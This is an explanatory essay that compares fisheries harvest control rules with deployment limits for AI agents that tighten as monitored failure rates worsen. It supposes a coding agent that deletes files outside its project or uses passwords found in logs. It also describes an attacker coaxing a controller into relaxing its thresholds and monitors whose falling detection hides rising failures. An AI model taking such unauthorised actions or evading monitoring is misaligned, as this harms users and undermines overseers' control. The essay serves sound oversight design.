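# Deployment limits for AI that tighten when monitored indicators worsen

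## What an indicator-driven limit consists of

An indicator-driven deployment limit is a rule that ties how widely or freely people may use an AI system to a quantity measured repeatedly while the system is in use. When the quantity worsens, the rule reduces permitted use on terms set in advance. The pattern comes from fisheries, where a harvest control rule sets the permitted catch from the estimated state of a fish stock and lowers it as the stock declines. No published proposal seems to set out such a rule for AI, so the comparison has to combine work on fisheries management, the monitoring of deployed software, and AI developers' safety policies, which developed separately.

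The closest parallel is probably *The CASE Framework* (2026), a design for how businesses might govern AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a payment service. It borrows the error budget from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. A company sets a target for the share of an agent's decisions that must be sound. The budget is the permitted share of failures multiplied by the number of decisions. With a target of 99.99 percent and 200,000 decisions (figures chosen here for illustration), the budget is 20 failures. Policy breaches, cost overruns and actions based on invented facts all count toward it. While enough of the budget remains, the agent's freedom may grow. As the budget runs down, the agent moves back toward human review, and once the budget is used up, all expansion stops.

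### The six parts

In a hypothetical example with illustrative numbers, a coding agent handles 200,000 tasks a day and normally takes 1 unauthorised action per 100,000 tasks, such as deleting files outside its project or using a password it found in a log. While the rate is at or below 2 per 100,000, customers may leave the agent running unattended for up to 8 hours. Between 2 and 5, the permitted time falls linearly to zero, and above 5 the agent may not run unattended.

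| Part | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What people measure, and how | Unauthorised actions per 100,000 tasks |
| Reference points | The readings at which the rule changes what it permits | 2 and 5 |
| Response function | How strict the limit is at each reading | 8 hours up to 2, then a straight line down to zero at 5 |
| Limit | Which freedom the rule adjusts | Hours the agent may run unattended |
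| Release rule | When a tightened limit may loosen again | Still open |
| Authority | Who applies the rule, and who may override it | The developer applies it; overrides still open |

Between the two reference points, the permitted unattended time is 8 × (5 − rate) ÷ 3 hours. A reading of 3.5 gives 8 × 1.5 ÷ 3, or 4 hours. In a day of 200,000 tasks, that reading means seven unauthorised actions, compared with the usual two, and each further action shortens customers' unattended time by another hour and twenty minutes. At ten actions, no unattended time remains, but customers can still use the agent while someone watches it work.

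*Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a study of agents in software development, argues that organisations should treat unattended time as a budgeted privilege, though people often quote it as a measure of how good an agent is. How long an agent should run depends not only on whether it can run for 30 minutes, eight hours or several days, but also on money, the damage a failure could do, and how much human attention is available for review. The paper proposes choosing the plan with the highest expected value after subtracting a weighted penalty for each of these last three factors, with the organisation setting the weights as a matter of policy. This method sets a limit for a task, and an indicator-driven rule adds the requirement that the limit change when the record of failures changes.

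The response function can have discrete levels instead of a slope. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), which concerns AI agents in finance, uses five levels. At the lowest, a human approves what the agent proposes; near the top, the agent acts alone and people audit it afterwards. Violations, or drift in behaviour across the population of agents, trigger a mandatory review, a downgrade or a suspension. Discrete levels are easier to explain and check than a slope, but a small difference in a reading near a threshold can make a large difference to the limit.

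Reference points are harder to set when the indicator combines several quantities. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) propose an index from −1 to +1 that is a weighted average of an agent's safety margins. The weights are 0.5 for drift in the agent's behaviour, 0.3 for unequal treatment of different groups, and 0.2 for the stability of the monitoring system. Their controller tightens when the index falls below 0.3. If drift has just crossed its bound, with a margin of −0.1, and the other two margins are 0.9, the index is 0.40. This rule would not trigger tightening, even though one of the three constraints has already failed. The controller therefore also tightens when any single margin reaches zero, or when the recent trend suggests that the whole index will soon reach zero. The paper offers theory and software but no empirical test so far.

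In the same design, the controller can only tighten limits, and a person has to do any loosening. Marín and Chaudhary's reason is that an attacker who could coax the system into relaxing its thresholds would make a drifting agent look healthy. They accept that needlessly tight limits will stay in place until an operator steps in. If the coding agent's limit depended only on the response function, a reading of 3.5 on Monday and 1.5 on Tuesday would take customers from 4 hours straight back to 8. Under a tighten-only rule, they would stay at 4 until somebody approved the return to 8. The finance ladder similarly requires formal approval for an upgrade and, where the stakes are material, independent evidence.

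In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which acts before or during operation to prevent a failure, from oversight, which either reviews what happened or operates at the level of policy. They argue that control requires either predefined limits or a human judging in real time. An indicator-driven limit combines oversight and control, for example by counting yesterday's unauthorised actions (oversight) and stopping today's run at a four-hour ceiling (control). They warn that preventive oversight ultimately needs a control, which applies here because an indicator that isn't connected to a limit only reports a problem. They also warn that oversight depends on detecting failures. No response function can make up for unauthorised actions that are never counted.

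An override is a decision by people not to apply the rule in a particular case. If the rate reads 3.5 because a faulty log counted some actions twice, whoever has the authority might leave the eight hours in place for the day. The rule would still apply the next day.

### Manheim's dynamic safety envelope

The idea of a limit that changes with circumstances predates today's AI agents. Machine learning systems fail in ways that call for human involvement, but having a human approve each decision is slow enough to remove much of the reason for using them. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) describes two existing approaches to this problem. If engineers fully understand a system's dynamics, they can prove a safety envelope. For example, a self-driving car may follow any policy that keeps enough distance to stop even when the car ahead brakes as hard as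 physics allows, and if every car obeys such rules, none will collide. If engineers don't understand the dynamics, they can install a circuit breaker like those in financial markets, which cap price movements without modeling their causes. Circuit breakers are simple but give much weaker assurance.

Manheim's dynamic safety envelope lies between them. Automated monitoring, possibly with human help, estimates the state of the system and its surroundings and sets limits to match. The AI acts at machine speed within those limits, and people adjust them more slowly because they need time to understand a shift. Manheim's example is software that bans propaganda accounts and learns from live data. An opponent could craft messages that corrupt its learning until it bans accounts the opponent has chosen. A statistical test for sudden changes in the bots' behaviour would detect the shift, and the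 software could then stop and wait for review, or leave the suspect data out of its training. Reviewers could compare the change with other data streams to see whether it was an attack or part of a wider trend.

Manheim added that someone other than the AI's operator, such as an industry consortium or a regulator, could set the envelope. He knew of no such system and called the idea a stopgap. Of the six parts, the propaganda example has an indicator, a response and a role for people. It has no schedule matching the AI's freedom to the size of the shift, and human review serves as its release rule. The example rightly separates the speed of human oversight from the speed of the AI. The same separation lets people govern how the coding agent runs without judging each of its 200,000 tasks.

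### Fixed caps, shutdowns, waiting periods and if-then commitments

A fixed cap has a limit but no indicator. If every coding agent may run for eight hours whatever its record, the limit is the same after a day with two unauthorised actions as after a day with twenty. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, criticise fixed rules of this sort, such as Italy's initial ban on ChatGPT. They argue that a regulator who writes one must know in advance which actions or outcomes are right, and that AI systems are too varied and change too fast for that. They prefer flexible duties on firms to manage their own risks under constant human vigilance. An indicator-driven limit falls between the two, because the permitted hours change but the formula that sets them is fixed. It therefore answers only part of their objection, since someone still has to choose the formula's numbers in advance.

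An emergency shutdown responds to an indicator, or at least an alarm, but its response is all or nothing, which suits harm that is already under way. One design can include both a shutdown and an indicator-driven limit. Marín and Chaudhary's controller, for example, tightens by degrees and imposes a full stop only when it can tighten no further. A calendar waiting period, by contrast, does not depend on readings. If a developer supervises every new agent for its first 30 days, supervision ends after day 30 regardless of the agent's record. A waiting period can still be part of an indicator-driven rule, for instance as a minimum time before release.

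If-then commitments are harder to distinguish from indicator-driven limits, because both announce a condition and a response in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if they are not ready. His example of a "tripwire capability" is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively until that person has a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests counting more than 10 percent as substantial, for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Once a model has the capability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail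 to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Because tests cannot establish exactly when a model gains the capability, the commitment can include a buffer by taking effect when the capability seems near.

An if-then commitment is triggered when a model becomes more capable, a change that developers usually check for before releasing it and seldom expect to reverse. The coding agent's rule is instead triggered by problems in use, which can rise and fall from week to week while the model stays the same. It therefore needs a release rule, whereas a developer under an if-then commitment can resume by building the safeguards. The term "indicator" can refer to either kind of trigger. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) says developers should set thresholds on "key risk indicators" that trigger mitigation, but names the model's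 level of capability as the most important of them. Its external indicators, such as growing use of language models for cybercrime, are closer to what would be monitored under a harvest control rule.

Karnofsky himself wrote that risks that build up over many small incidents may be too hard to prepare for in advance, and that noticing and reacting may work better than precommitment. An indicator-driven limit is an attempt to do both, by committing beforehand to how one will react. This requires less foresight than naming a dangerous capability in a model nobody has built, but it still requires some, because a developer that counts only unauthorised file deletions will not notice harm that arrives by another route. If-then commitments can also be unclear. When the AI developer Anthropic (2026) revised its own policy, it reported that pre-set capability levels were "far more ambiguous than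 we anticipated".

### Limits on use and limits on capability

These limits restrict what people may do with a model that already exists, whereas a capability cap restricts how capable a model anyone may build. *Keep the Future Human*, which proposes an international agreement not to build superintelligence, calls for hard caps that are as unambiguous as possible and enforced by controlling the computing power that advanced AI needs. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes the same distinction in analyzing risk. It separates a system's intrinsic factors, which are its capabilities and propensities, from extrinsic factors such as the deployment context. It concentrates on the extrinsic factors because people understand too little about how the intrinsic ones contribute to a loss of control.

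Cutting the coding agent's limit from 8 hours to 4 leaves it as capable as before, so the cut is easy to reverse but gives no protection against a stolen copy. Deployment limits work only where someone controls users' access to the model. Manheim and Homewood point out that when a chatbot's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are openly published, its developer will generally have no oversight once others deploy it, and those others can bypass its controls by further training. The developer then has neither a reliable indicator nor a limit to adjust.

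### A withdrawal with no threshold

An indicator-driven limit is hardest to distinguish from a pause that people decide case by case, since both may respond to the same figures. Suppose a developer releases a model, users complain loudly in public, and the developer withdraws it within a week. Use has gone down because a signal got worse. But nobody had said in advance which complaints would count, how many would be too many, whether the response would be a warning, a partial restriction or full withdrawal, or what would bring the model back. The withdrawal was quite possibly the right decision, but it was a discretionary pause, because it had a limit and someone with authority but lacked the other four parts of an indicator-driven limit.

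The same withdrawal would have followed from an indicator-driven limit if the developer had announced before release that more than 50 verified complaints per million conversations in a week would send users back to the previous model until the cause was fixed. That limit would have been crude, with only a single step. A threshold recorded only in an internal memo would also qualify, but outsiders could not tell whether the withdrawal was planned or improvised.

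A published threshold that the developer may rewrite at any time is harder to classify. Karnofsky, defending Anthropic's revision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that rigid commitments make the wrong action harder if their makers foresaw the future well, but make the right action harder if they did not. A critic in the comments on that post replied that developers have not committed to pausing under a condition if they can change the commitment at any time. For the purpose of a definition, a developer may revise its reference points for future readings without abandoning the rule. But if it sees a rate of 6 and only then moves the upper reference point from 5 to 8, its response to that reading is discretionary.

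## How fisheries cut catches when a stock declines

A harvest control rule starts from an estimate of a stock's biomass. A stock is a population of one species that managers treat as a unit, and its biomass is the total weight of its fish. Most rules count only fish old enough to spawn, because they produce the next generation. The rule adjusts fishing mortality, written F, which is the rate at which fishing removes fish from the stock. F is a continuous rate, so an F of 0.3 held for a year removes about 26 percent of the fish if nothing else kills any. When F is small, the year's catch is roughly F times the biomass, and the examples below use that approximation.

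### Maximum sustainable yield and reference points

An unfished stock stays near the largest size its waters can support, where births and growth just replace deaths. Once fishing thins it out, the remaining fish have more food and space, and the stock produces a surplus that people can catch without shrinking it further. Maximum sustainable yield (MSY) is the largest average catch the stock can support over the long term. F_MSY is the fishing mortality that produces this yield, and B_MSY is the biomass around which the stock fluctuates when fished at F_MSY.

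In the simplest textbook model, a stock of biomass B adds r × B × (1 − B/K) tonnes a year, where K is the unfished biomass and r is the growth rate when fish are scarce. This surplus peaks at rK/4 when B is half of K, and an F of r/2 then takes all of it. Suppose r is 0.6 and K is 200,000 tonnes (all the tonnages in these examples are invented). B_MSY is then 100,000 tonnes, F_MSY is 0.3, and the maximum sustainable yield is 30,000 tonnes a year.

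Suppose that a run of poor breeding years reduces the stock to 60,000 tonnes, which adds only 25,200 tonnes a year. If managers keep the catch at 30,000 tonnes, which the healthy stock could sustain, F rises to 0.5 and the stock loses 4,800 tonnes in the first year. It loses more in every later year, because a smaller stock adds less, and in this model the fish run out in the sixth year.

Managers guard against this with reference points. A target reference point is a value they aim for, while a limit reference point marks a condition they want to avoid. The Mediterranean's regional fisheries commission (GFCM, 2014) recommends a target, a limit and a threshold between them, ideally for both biomass and fishing pressure. Using both measures is sensible because heavy fishing may soon shrink a large stock, while a small stock may already be recovering under light fishing.

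### The sloping rule

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) is the intergovernmental body whose scientists advise on catches in the Northeast Atlantic. Its basic advice rule is:

F = F_MSY × min(1, B / B_trigger)

The "min" takes the smaller of 1 and the ratio of the stock's biomass to a trigger value, B_trigger. Above B_trigger, the advised F stays at F_MSY however large the stock becomes. Below it, the advised F falls in proportion to biomass. Winker, Cardinale and colleagues (2025), in *The ICES MSY approach to reference point estimation is not precautionary*, give this as the rule that ICES uses in the simulations behind its reference points.

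If F_MSY is 0.3 and B_trigger is 100,000 tonnes (set equal to B_MSY here only to keep the arithmetic simple), a stock of 100,000 tonnes allows a catch of about 30,000 tonnes. At 60,000 tonnes, F falls to 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18, and the catch falls to about 0.18 × 60,000, or 10,800 tonnes. A 40 percent decline in the stock therefore reduces the catch by 64 percent. Holding F constant would have reduced the catch only to 18,000 tonnes, because the same share would be taken from a smaller stock. The slope also reduces the share, so below the trigger the catch shrinks with the square of the biomass.

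That extra cut lets the stock rebuild. At 60,000 tonnes the model stock adds 25,200 tonnes and the fleet takes 10,800, which leaves 74,400 tonnes a year later. The rule then permits an F of 0.22. After three years the stock is back to about 93,000 tonnes and F is close to its old level. Nobody has to approve the loosening, because the same slope that lowered F raises it as the stock recovers. Marín and Chaudhary's controller for AI agents, by contrast, can only tighten.

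In the terms used for the coding agent, spawning biomass is the indicator, B_trigger is a reference point, the slope is the response function, and F is the limit. Here a low reading is bad, whereas for unauthorised actions a high reading was bad. ICES only advises on catches, and governments set them.

### Closing the fishery at a floor

The formula alone never fully closes a fishery, because it allows some fishing at any biomass above zero. Winker and colleagues note that the rule ICES applies in its annual advice also sets F to zero if spawning biomass is below B_lim in the year the advice covers. B_lim is the limit reference point for biomass, the size below which a stock probably reproduces less well.

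This provision can matter more than the slope. ICES commonly sets B_trigger as a multiple of B_lim. If the multiple were 1.4, B_lim in the example would be about 71,400 tonnes, and a stock of 60,000 tonnes would get advice for no catch instead of 10,800 tonnes. The permitted catch would also drop from about 15,300 tonnes just above B_lim to zero just below it. A small error in the stock estimate could then decide whether the fleet fishes that year. Discrete levels in the AI designs have the same weakness.

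The "40-10" rule, which the Pacific Fishery Management Council uses for many groundfish stocks off the US West Coast, closes the fishery more gradually. Cuts begin when the stock falls below 40 percent of its unfished biomass, and the permitted catch then declines in a straight line to zero at 10 percent. In the example, cuts would begin at 80,000 tonnes and the fishery would close at 20,000.

| Stock (tonnes) | Catch on the ICES slope alone | ICES slope with closure below 71,400 | 40-10 rule |
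|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 80,000 | 19,200 | 19,200 | 24,000 |
| 60,000 | 10,800 | 0 | 16,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,800 | 0 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, the 40-10 rule permits more fishing than the ICES slope until the stock falls to about 24,500 tonnes. A rule's strictness therefore depends more on where the cuts start and how steep they are than on whether it has a closure point. A rule that starts cutting late relies on the stock being able to rebuild from a low level.

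### The 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement

The idea of agreeing beforehand what to do at a reference point entered international law with the UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, which covers stocks that straddle national boundaries or migrate long distances. Its central duty, quoted in Pew's *Reference Points & Rules*, is to determine "stock-specific reference points and the action to be taken if they are exceeded". Under Annex II, managers are to use limits and targets, keep the risk of crossing the limits very low, and use the reference points to trigger measures agreed in advance. Where information is poor, they are to set provisional reference points, perhaps borrowed from similar, better-known stocks, and monitor the fishery more closely until they can revise them.

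Annex II contains no formula like the one above. ICES had been giving advice for decades before it changed its framework to a harvest control rule aimed at maximum sustainable yield (MSY). *Ices advisory framework 1977-2012* dates this change to 2009. ICES's current general guidance, *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2023), still cites Annex II as its source for applying the precautionary approach within an MSY framework.

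Annex II makes F_MSY a minimum standard for limit reference points, according to the summary by IISD, which reported on the negotiations. F_MSY is therefore a ceiling on fishing, though many fisheries bodies had treated it as a target. The difference is large in practice, because a fleet that aims for F_MSY with some error will exceed it about half the time. The scientific committee of the Atlantic tuna commission noted early on that Annex II potentially conflicted with the commission's own convention, which implied that F_MSY was the target, in a passage reproduced by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

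Researchers still disagree about how ICES should use F_MSY. Winker and colleagues want it to be the upper limit of ICES advice, and argue that cutting F to around 60 percent of F_MSY would lose less than 5 percent of the long-term yield. The textbook stock above would lose 16 percent, because the loss depends on how flat a stock's yield curve is. An ICES workshop on reference points ended without a consensus on a revised framework. The report of another workshop, *Workshop on the calculation and evaluation of new reference point*, considered a lower target and named short-term losses in catches as its main drawback. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives* (Melnychuk, Banobi and Hilborn, 2013) notes a recent tendency among managers in some regions to fish stocks below their maximum sustainable yield.

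### Testing a rule on simulated stocks

Nobody can try out several harvest control rules on the same real stock and then compare the results. Fisheries scientists instead use management strategy evaluation, which tests a rule on simulated stocks whose true condition the modelers know. It runs in a loop:

1. Scientists build many versions of the stock. The versions differ in things that nobody knows exactly, such as how many young fish survive, how fast they grow and how many die of natural causes.
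2. For each simulated year, they generate the data that a survey or the fleet's records would have produced, including sampling errors.
3. They estimate the biomass from those imperfect data, as real assessors would.
4. They apply the rule to the estimate, not to the true biomass, and turn the result into a permitted catch.
5. They remove a catch from the simulated stock, usually with some error because fleets don't take exactly what managers allow, and let the survivors grow and breed. The next year starts from what remains.
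6. After decades of simulated years and many repetitions, they compare rules by average catch, by how much catches vary from year to year, and by how often the stock fell below its limit.

In the Northeast Atlantic, ICES considers a rule precautionary if the stock has at most a 5 percent chance of falling below B_lim. Among the rules that pass, it prefers those with the highest yield. Winker and colleagues count about 30 special requests between 2013 and 2019 that involved evaluating rules this way, covering 24 stocks.

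Errors accumulate through the loop. Suppose the true biomass is 60,000 tonnes but the assessment puts it at 72,000, which is 20 percent too high. The rule then prescribes an F of 0.216 and a catch of about 15,600 tonnes, 44 percent more than it would have prescribed with an accurate assessment. The true F is 0.26 instead of 0.18. The rule's slope makes it respond as strongly to an assessment error as to a real decline. The extra catch also leaves fewer fish for next year, so the error still has effects after the assessors have corrected it.

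Delay has a similar effect. For the stocks that Winker and colleagues studied, each assessment uses data up to the previous year and produces advice for the following year. Scientists fill the gap with a short forecast, which assumes that growth and the number of young fish match recent averages. If breeding fails in the meantime, the forecast won't reflect it. A stock that falls by 15 percent a year from 100,000 tonnes would be about 72,000 tonnes two years later. If the forecast didn't include this decline, the rule would still permit a catch of 30,000 tonnes, about twice what it would permit based on the current stock size.

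About three-quarters of the data-rich ICES stocks have reference points from EQSIM, a program that projects stocks forward under fixed levels of fishing and largely leaves out the lag between monitoring and control. Winker and colleagues tested how much the lag matters by simulating four recently assessed stocks in a closed loop that included it. For three of the four, fishing at the official F_MSY broke the 5 percent limit on risk. For the fourth, the official value was still higher than the F_MSY estimated within the stock's own assessment.

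Four stocks are a small sample, and the test was simplified. The researchers added random error to the true biomass instead of rerunning the full assessment each year, and they acknowledge that this shortcut cannot capture all the uncertainty. But the result is troubling because scientists had already checked these reference points in simulations that assumed information arrived sooner than it does.

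A simulation can also cover a wide range of conditions. *An Evaluation of Rebuilding Policies for U.S. Fisheries* (Benson, Cooper and Carruthers, 2016) compared the existing US approach to rebuilding depleted stocks with three alternatives across six types of life history and five fishery scenarios, for 30 combinations in all. A rule that does well in only a few of them is a poor choice for a stock whose biology is uncertain. Management strategy evaluation still can't protect against problems that modelers left out of the simulation.

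### Lowering the catch when the assessment is poor

Stock assessments are never exact, so many managers add an uncertainty buffer, a margin that lowers the permitted catch when they know less. One way is to use a higher reference point. Colm Lordan of ICES describes B_pa, a biomass level set above B_lim, as a buffer against assessment errors. If managers start cutting catches at B_pa, the stock will probably still be above B_lim even if the assessment slightly overestimated it.

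Another way is to reduce the catch itself by an amount that grows with the uncertainty, as several US regional councils do. Suppose scientists estimate the largest sustainable catch at 30,000 tonnes, and their errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with standard deviation σ. If managers accept a 45 percent chance of exceeding the true figure, they multiply the estimate by e^(−0.126σ). The permitted catch is then about 28,200 tonnes if σ is 0.5 (a good assessment), 26,500 if σ is 1, and 23,300 if σ is 2 (a very poor assessment). If managers accepted only a 40 percent chance, they would allow about 18,100 tonnes with σ at 2.

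The buffer gives fishers a reason to want better science, because a more precise assessment raises the permitted catch even if the estimate of the stock stays the same. It also separates a technical judgment from a political one, since scientists estimate how wrong they might be and managers decide how much risk to accept. Its weak point is σ, the scientists' estimate of their own error, because the buffer will be too small if that estimate is too low.

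Some stocks lack the data needed to apply the sloping rule. More than 60 percent of the stocks that ICES advises on lack full assessments, according to the ICES guidance for such stocks, though Winker and colleagues note that stocks with full assessments account for nearly 90 percent of landings in the Northeast Atlantic. According to ICES's *Introduction to the advice on fishing opportunities 2022*, the least-known categories of stocks fall under a separate precautionary approach dating from 2012. It includes a standard 20 percent cut in the advised catch where scientists can't judge the state of the stock.

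The reference points are uncertain too. In a technical paper, FAO warns that model-based reference points are known only approximately, often with a poorly defined error. They also go out of date as the climate, predators and prey change. In its general guidance, ICES considers its MSY reference points valid for only about 5 to 10 years. A buffer that covers only error in the biomass estimate leaves out the uncertainty in B_trigger.

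### Whether managed stocks do better

The broadest evidence comes from *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn, Amoroso and colleagues, 2020), which compiled trends in abundance and fishing pressure for scientifically assessed stocks. These stocks make up about half of the reported global marine catch. The database covers 882 stocks, up from 166 in 2009, according to *Fish populations around the world are improving* (2020), an explainer by Sustainable Fisheries UW at the University of Washington, where Hilborn works. On average, fishing pressure rose and abundance fell until the mid-1990s, and then both trends reversed. Hilborn and colleagues found that average abundance was at target levels and increasing. Regions with less-developed management had three times the harvest rate and half the abundance of the assessed stocks.

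Many fish stocks can remain depleted even when the average has recovered. Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021), in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, summarised the same global database in ten plausible ways, for example by weighting large stocks more heavily or by using a stricter biomass target. Six methods supported the claim that stocks had recovered on average, and four did not. Up to 48 percent of individual stocks remained below their biomass targets, and up to 46 percent were still declining. Their figures do support a fall in fishing pressure, with the share of stocks fished too hard dropping from a peak of 59 percent in 1989 to 40 percent in 2016. The recovery of the fish is less certain, as one would expect if managers have more control over fishing than over conditions in the sea.

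Neither comparison isolates the effect of harvest control rules. A closer test uses the management histories of 288 assessed stocks from 17 regions, which record when each stock first came under measures such as surveys, catch limits, harvest control rules or a rebuilding plan. A rebuilding plan is an emergency program that closes the fishery or cuts catches sharply. Because the dates differ between stocks, a statistical model can compare each stock's trend before and after a measure began.

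In that model, fishing pressure in a developed fishery with no management rose by 3 to 5 percent a year relative to its target, while biomass fell by 3 to 4 percent. With a rebuilding plan added to other measures, fishing pressure dropped by about 56 percent in the first year, and biomass then grew by 5 to 7 percent a year. Harvest control rules considered separately had only a slight positive effect on biomass. Most other measures had no significant effect individually but helped in combination.

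That is modest support for the rule itself, but it may understate the benefit. A harvest control rule works only with surveys, assessments and enforceable catch limits, and it is hard to measure the combined effect of these measures with a model that estimates each one separately. The analysis also suggests that managing a stock well from the start avoids the need for emergency measures. The simulated average stock never fell far enough to need a rebuilding plan under strong management, whereas under weak management it was repeatedly overfished and rebuilt, with catches averaging about three-quarters of the maximum sustainable yield.

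The larger problem is that managers did not assign any of these measures at random. They tend to adopt rebuilding plans when a stock is in bad condition, and such stocks have more room to improve. The analysis of the 288 stocks did not correct for this. Well-managed stocks are also better measured. *Drivers and rates of stock assessments in the United States* cites global studies that found management most effective where scientists measure stocks most completely. According to Sustainable Fisheries UW, the poor condition of unassessed stocks is almost certainly due to the link between a country's financial and scientific capacity and its ability to manage fisheries.

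When fishery experts in 28 countries rated their national systems, the scores for research, management, enforcement and socioeconomic conditions were strongly correlated (0.66 to 0.82), so it is hard to tell which of them helped the fish. A rich country with honest officials, good surveys and patrol boats might do almost as well by negotiating catch limits each year as by setting them with a formula. The stocks in the worst condition are probably also missing from the data, since over half of the world's landings come from regions where formal assessments are rare.

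There is therefore fairly strong evidence on whole management systems but little for the formula alone. Anyone who adopts the formula without the surveys, enforcement and testing that accompany it in fisheries has little reason to expect the same results.

### Five conditions on which the rule depends

A deployment limit built on the same pattern would need the same five conditions that a harvest control rule needs to protect a stock.

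The indicator has to track the stock. Assessors estimate biomass from surveys, the ages of sampled fish and the fleet's logbooks, and the rule responds to that estimate. If the estimate stays high while the stock collapses, the rule will keep permitting full catches. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992 only after the stock had fallen to 7 percent of earlier levels (Khetan, Hejjaji and Josephson, 2023, *Are we running out of fish?*).

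The whole cycle, from collecting data to changing what boats do, has to move faster than the stock can decline. An annual assessment with a two-year lag is tolerable for a fish that lives 15 years, because one bad year changes the adult stock only a little. The same schedule is nearly useless for an animal that lives about a year, such as a squid, because the generation that scientists measured is dead before the new limit applies.

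A catch rule can rebuild a stock only if the stock recovers when fishing falls, because the rule can't repair damage from other causes. In its advice for 2026, ICES (2025) reported that many stocks in the Celtic Seas were declining even though fishing mortality had fallen over the previous decade, because too few young fish were joining them. More of these stocks had dropped below B_lim. Cutting the catch may still be right in such a case because it avoids making things worse, but it will not restore the indicator, and a rule that reopens the fishery only after the stock recovers may keep it closed for a very long time.

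For the rule to work, people have to obey it. Of the 288 stocks, 88 had been under a rebuilding plan for at least five of the latest ten years of data. Biomass grew in 69 of these, and 14 of the other 19 were still being fished too hard in most or all of those years. The authorities themselves sometimes disobey the rule by setting catches above the advised level. For example, the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)296* (2025) describes by-catch allowances for Baltic stocks with zero-catch advice. These allowances kept other fisheries open.

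The people whose catch is limited must not control the stock assessment that sets the limit. Research vessels can survey a stock without the fleet's help, but logbooks and landing records come from people whose income depends on the result. If fishers underreport their catch, as appears to have happened with southern bluefin tuna, both the assessment and the limit will be wrong. Even accurate data can often be interpreted in several defensible ways, and Britten and colleagues point to strong short-term incentives to follow the most optimistic interpretation, a bias they say contributed to past collapses.

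## What to monitor in a deployed AI system

Canada managed its northern cod with annual assessments and quotas, and its stated target from 1984 was to land about 16 percent of the fishable stock each year. The stock collapsed anyway, partly because the figures managers relied on looked good for too long. Quotas rose from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 by 1984, and *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a briefing for Canada's Parliament, describes a widespread belief that the stock was recovering.

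In January 1989, government scientists put the stock at about two-thirds of their 1987 estimate. They had underestimated fishing mortality, and keeping to the target would have required a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister chose 235,000 to limit job losses. By 1992 the spawning biomass was between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, compared with about 400,000 four years earlier and 1.6 million thirty years earlier. The government cut the quota by only 29 percent between 1988 and 1991. It cut the quota again in February 1992, to 120,000 tonnes, and closed the fishery that summer.

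### Why catch rates stayed high

Research vessels tow their nets through areas with many fish and areas with few, so their catches show how the fish are spread out. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* compares such tows from 1981 to 1992. The share of tows that caught less than 100 kg of cod rose from 76 to 97 percent, and the share that caught between 100 and 500 kg fell from 22 to 2 percent. But tows that caught more than 500 kg stayed at about 1.5 percent of the total until 1992, when they disappeared. The paper attributes this to a small, constant number of dense shoals, which persisted because fish from the sparser areas around them kept joining.

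Trawler captains look for dense shoals, and as long as they can find one, they catch about as much per hour as before. Suppose the three kinds of tow averaged 30, 250 and 800 kg (invented figures). The average survey tow would have fallen from about 90 kg to 46 kg, while a captain who found a dense shoal would have caught 800 kg in either year.

Fisheries scientists call this hyperstability, meaning that the catch rate falls more slowly than the stock. They often write the catch rate as q × B^β, where B is the biomass and q is a constant. The catch rate is proportional to biomass when β is 1 and hyperstable when β is below 1. With β at 0.3, a stock that has lost 90 percent of its biomass still gives half the old catch rate. Assessors who inferred biomass from that catch rate would estimate that the textbook stock had 50,000 of its original 100,000 tonnes left, when it had only 10,000. The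 sloping rule would then permit a catch of about 7,500 tonnes instead of the 300 tonnes permitted under an accurate estimate.

By the time a hyperstable catch rate drops sharply, most of the fish are gone. According to Emery, European boats working just outside Canadian waters caught 21,600 tonnes of cod from January to April 1991, but only 6,900 tonnes in the same months of 1992 with a similar number of vessels.

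Inshore fishers had an earlier warning. Their traps and nets stay in one place and catch only the fish that come to them. Their catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986, while the offshore catch rose from 117,000 to 179,000, and the inshore fishers questioned the official view of the stock. But the inshore catch was back at 113,000 tonnes in 1990, two years before the closure, so managers who relied on it alone would also have been misled.

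Monitoring an AI agent can go wrong in the same way. The recorded rate of unauthorised actions is the true rate multiplied by the share that the developer's monitors detect. Suppose the coding agent's true rate is 2.5 per 100,000 tasks and monitors detect 80 percent, so the recorded rate is 2. If the true rate doubles to 5 while detection falls to 40 percent, the recorded rate is still 2. Customers keep their full 8 hours of unattended use, although they should have none at the true rate.

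### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes while there is still time to prevent harm, whereas a lagging indicator changes after harm has occurred. Lagging indicators are usually closer to what people care about, because a count of harmful events measures harm directly. Leading indicators rely on a theory that connects them with harm, and that theory may be wrong. The main candidate indicators for AI differ in whether they are leading or lagging and in what people have to count.

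| Indicator | What people count | Out of what | How soon it moves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Confirmed harmful events | Tasks or hours of use | After the harm, sometimes by months | Near misses, and harm nobody traces to the AI |
| Successful misuse | Prohibited requests that obtain real help | Known attempts, or all conversations | After the first successes come to light | Misuse that resembles ordinary use |
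| Safeguard failures under testing | Attacks that get through | Attacks tried with a fixed effort | Before harm, if testers work regularly | Attacks that testers have not thought of |
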